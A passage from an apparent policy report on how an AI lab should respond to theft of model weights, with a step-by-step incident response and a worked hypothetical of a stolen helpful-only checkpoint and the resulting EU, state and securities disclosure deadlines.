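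The existing rules allow the safer arrangement. The Code asks signatories to give independent evaluators access to a released model's least restricted version, such as the helpful-only model, but signatories can provide that access through an interface, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. Illinois lets a developer require auditors to work on site and forbid them to copy anything. Outsiders can't tell which arrangement applies under the federal framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that the administration would not release the details.

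### The response, in order

Staff first have to confirm what was taken. The original file usually stays in place after a theft, so they have to compare storage records, network traffic and the lab's inventory of copies. They need to identify the exact version, because a helpful-only model calls for a different warning from a checkpoint that can barely answer a question. They also need to find out whether the thief got encrypted files, the keys, or both.

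The lab should then cut off access, and if data is still leaving, it should do so without waiting to be certain. Staff should block the connection, suspend the accounts involved and replace any passwords or keys the intruder could have read. Disconnecting a machine from the network is usually better than switching it off, since its memory may hold the only trace of the intruder's programs. If the thief has only encrypted weights, the lab can re-encrypt its own copies with a new key and destroy the old one, but it should still prepare for the possibility that the thief copied the old key first.

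The lab has to preserve evidence alongside this work, because ordinary systems overwrite their own records. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* warns that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company notices an incident, and it calls on companies to start keeping that information beforehand. Investigators should work on copies of the logs and disks and store the originals where neither the suspected insider nor the lab's AI agents can change them.

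Staff can then trace the source through account records, building access logs and any hidden mark unique to each copy. A mark is most useful when a copy surfaces in public, as a copy of Mistral's model did. An account name alone is weak evidence against an employee, since an intruder or an agent may have used the account.

The lab should tell the police, the relevant security agencies and its cloud provider before it knows everything, because they may recognise the attacker or be able to stop a transfer. Testers and other labs that use the same supplier also need a warning. Fireworks' early assurance about its customers' models shows the danger of announcing that nothing was lost before the investigation is finished.

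If copies appear online, the lab can ask hosting sites to remove them. Meta tried this with LLaMA, but the files kept spreading. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a computer calculates them. A lab may therefore need to rely on trade-secret law or a site's own rules. Removal still slows casual downloading, and an early request helps show that the lab hasn't abandoned its trade secret.

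Finally, the lab has to help potential targets prepare for attacks that use the model. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the lab can run its own copy to find them first and send fixes to the companies and volunteers who maintain the software. If tests found that the model has serious biological abilities, the lab needs to tell health agencies and companies that make DNA to order. This step takes the longest, so the lab should begin it as soon as a theft looks likely.

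| Step | Before copies are public | Once copies are public |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the version | Shows whom to warn and what to look for | Still essential |
| Cut off access | May stop an incomplete transfer | Protects other models, but can't recall this one |
| Preserve evidence | Helps find the thief and every copy | Helps prosecution and repairs |
| Trace the source | May lead police to the only copy | Prevents a second loss |
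| Tell authorities and partners | May allow a seizure or a blocked transfer | Helps them defend themselves |
| Seek removal | Rarely applies | Slows the spread for a while |
| Prepare likely targets | Gives them a head start | The most useful step left |

### A worked example: a missing helpful-only checkpoint

Suppose a Californian lab plans to release a model on Monday 3 May 2027. The lab has more than $500 million in revenue, operates the model in New York and Illinois, and has signed the European Code. Training has used 3 × 10^26 operations. On Monday 1 March, a routine check finds that the helpful-only checkpoint is missing from the testing cluster.

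By the afternoon, the lab has learned from its records that a contractor's account read the whole 2-terabyte file on Saturday and then deleted it. About 620 gigabytes left the cluster through a connection that was exempt from the egress limit. That is less than a third of the file's size, but it is enough to hold all of the model's trillion weights, which take up only 500 gigabytes when rounded to half a byte each. The lab should assume that someone has a complete, slightly degraded copy that does not refuse requests.

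#### Training

The lab stops all work on the testing cluster and pauses post-training of the release candidate. An intruder who could delete one checkpoint might have altered another, so staff check the remaining files against fingerprints (short codes calculated from each file's contents) that the lab recorded when it saved the files. Post-training can resume once the fingerprints match and the lab has closed the intruder's route in and replaced its credentials, since abandoning the model would not take it away from the thief. The lab should wait longer before training a stronger successor, because doing so on machines the intruder may still control could lead to a worse loss.

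#### Release

Releasing early would give defenders the model sooner and reduce the thief's advantage, but the lab would have to skip tests that protect everyone else. A better choice is to give selected defenders supervised access in March and keep 3 May as a provisional release date. In the weeks between, testers can attack the helpful-only version as a thief would, then check whether the same attacks work on the release candidate. If they do and retraining doesn't stop them, the lab should delay the release.

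Under the Code, a signatory may proceed with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable. The theft undermines the security part of that judgement, so the lab has to redo it before May and explain the result to the AI Office. If the lab takes part in the federal framework, government access could begin on 3 April. The lab should tell officials about the theft well before then, and offer them a running model rather than another copy of the weights.

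#### Disclosure

The table adds a second event to show how the deadlines change. On 20 March, the lab learns that criminals used the stolen model in an attack that injured a hospital patient.

| What the lab knows | EU Code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: someone has probably stolen the weights, with no known harm | Report by 6 March, then updates at least every four weeks | No report required | No report required |
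| 20 March: the theft has led to a serious injury | Report the injury by 4 April | Report by 4 April | Report by 23 March |
| 20 March: more injuries appear imminent | Include in the reports above | Alert a suitable authority by 21 March | Alert a suitable authority by 21 March |

A lab whose shares trade publicly in the United States may have to tell investors sooner than it has to tell any American AI regulator. Securities rules require the lab to file a public disclosure within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material, unless the Attorney General allows a delay. If the lab decided this on Tuesday 2 March, the filing would be due on Monday 8 March.

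The lab should not wait for these deadlines. It should call the FBI and its cloud provider on 1 March, and warn the most exposed defenders within a day or two. A public announcement is a harder decision because it could reveal to buyers that a copy exists and alert a thief whom police are close to finding. A short delay at the investigators' request is therefore reasonable, unless copies start to circulate or attacks begin.

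In its first statement, the lab should name the version, disclose that it does not refuse harmful requests, and separate what the lab has confirmed from what it suspects. California and New York prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A lab that had seen the 620-gigabyte transfer could not defend saying "We have no evidence that weights were taken."
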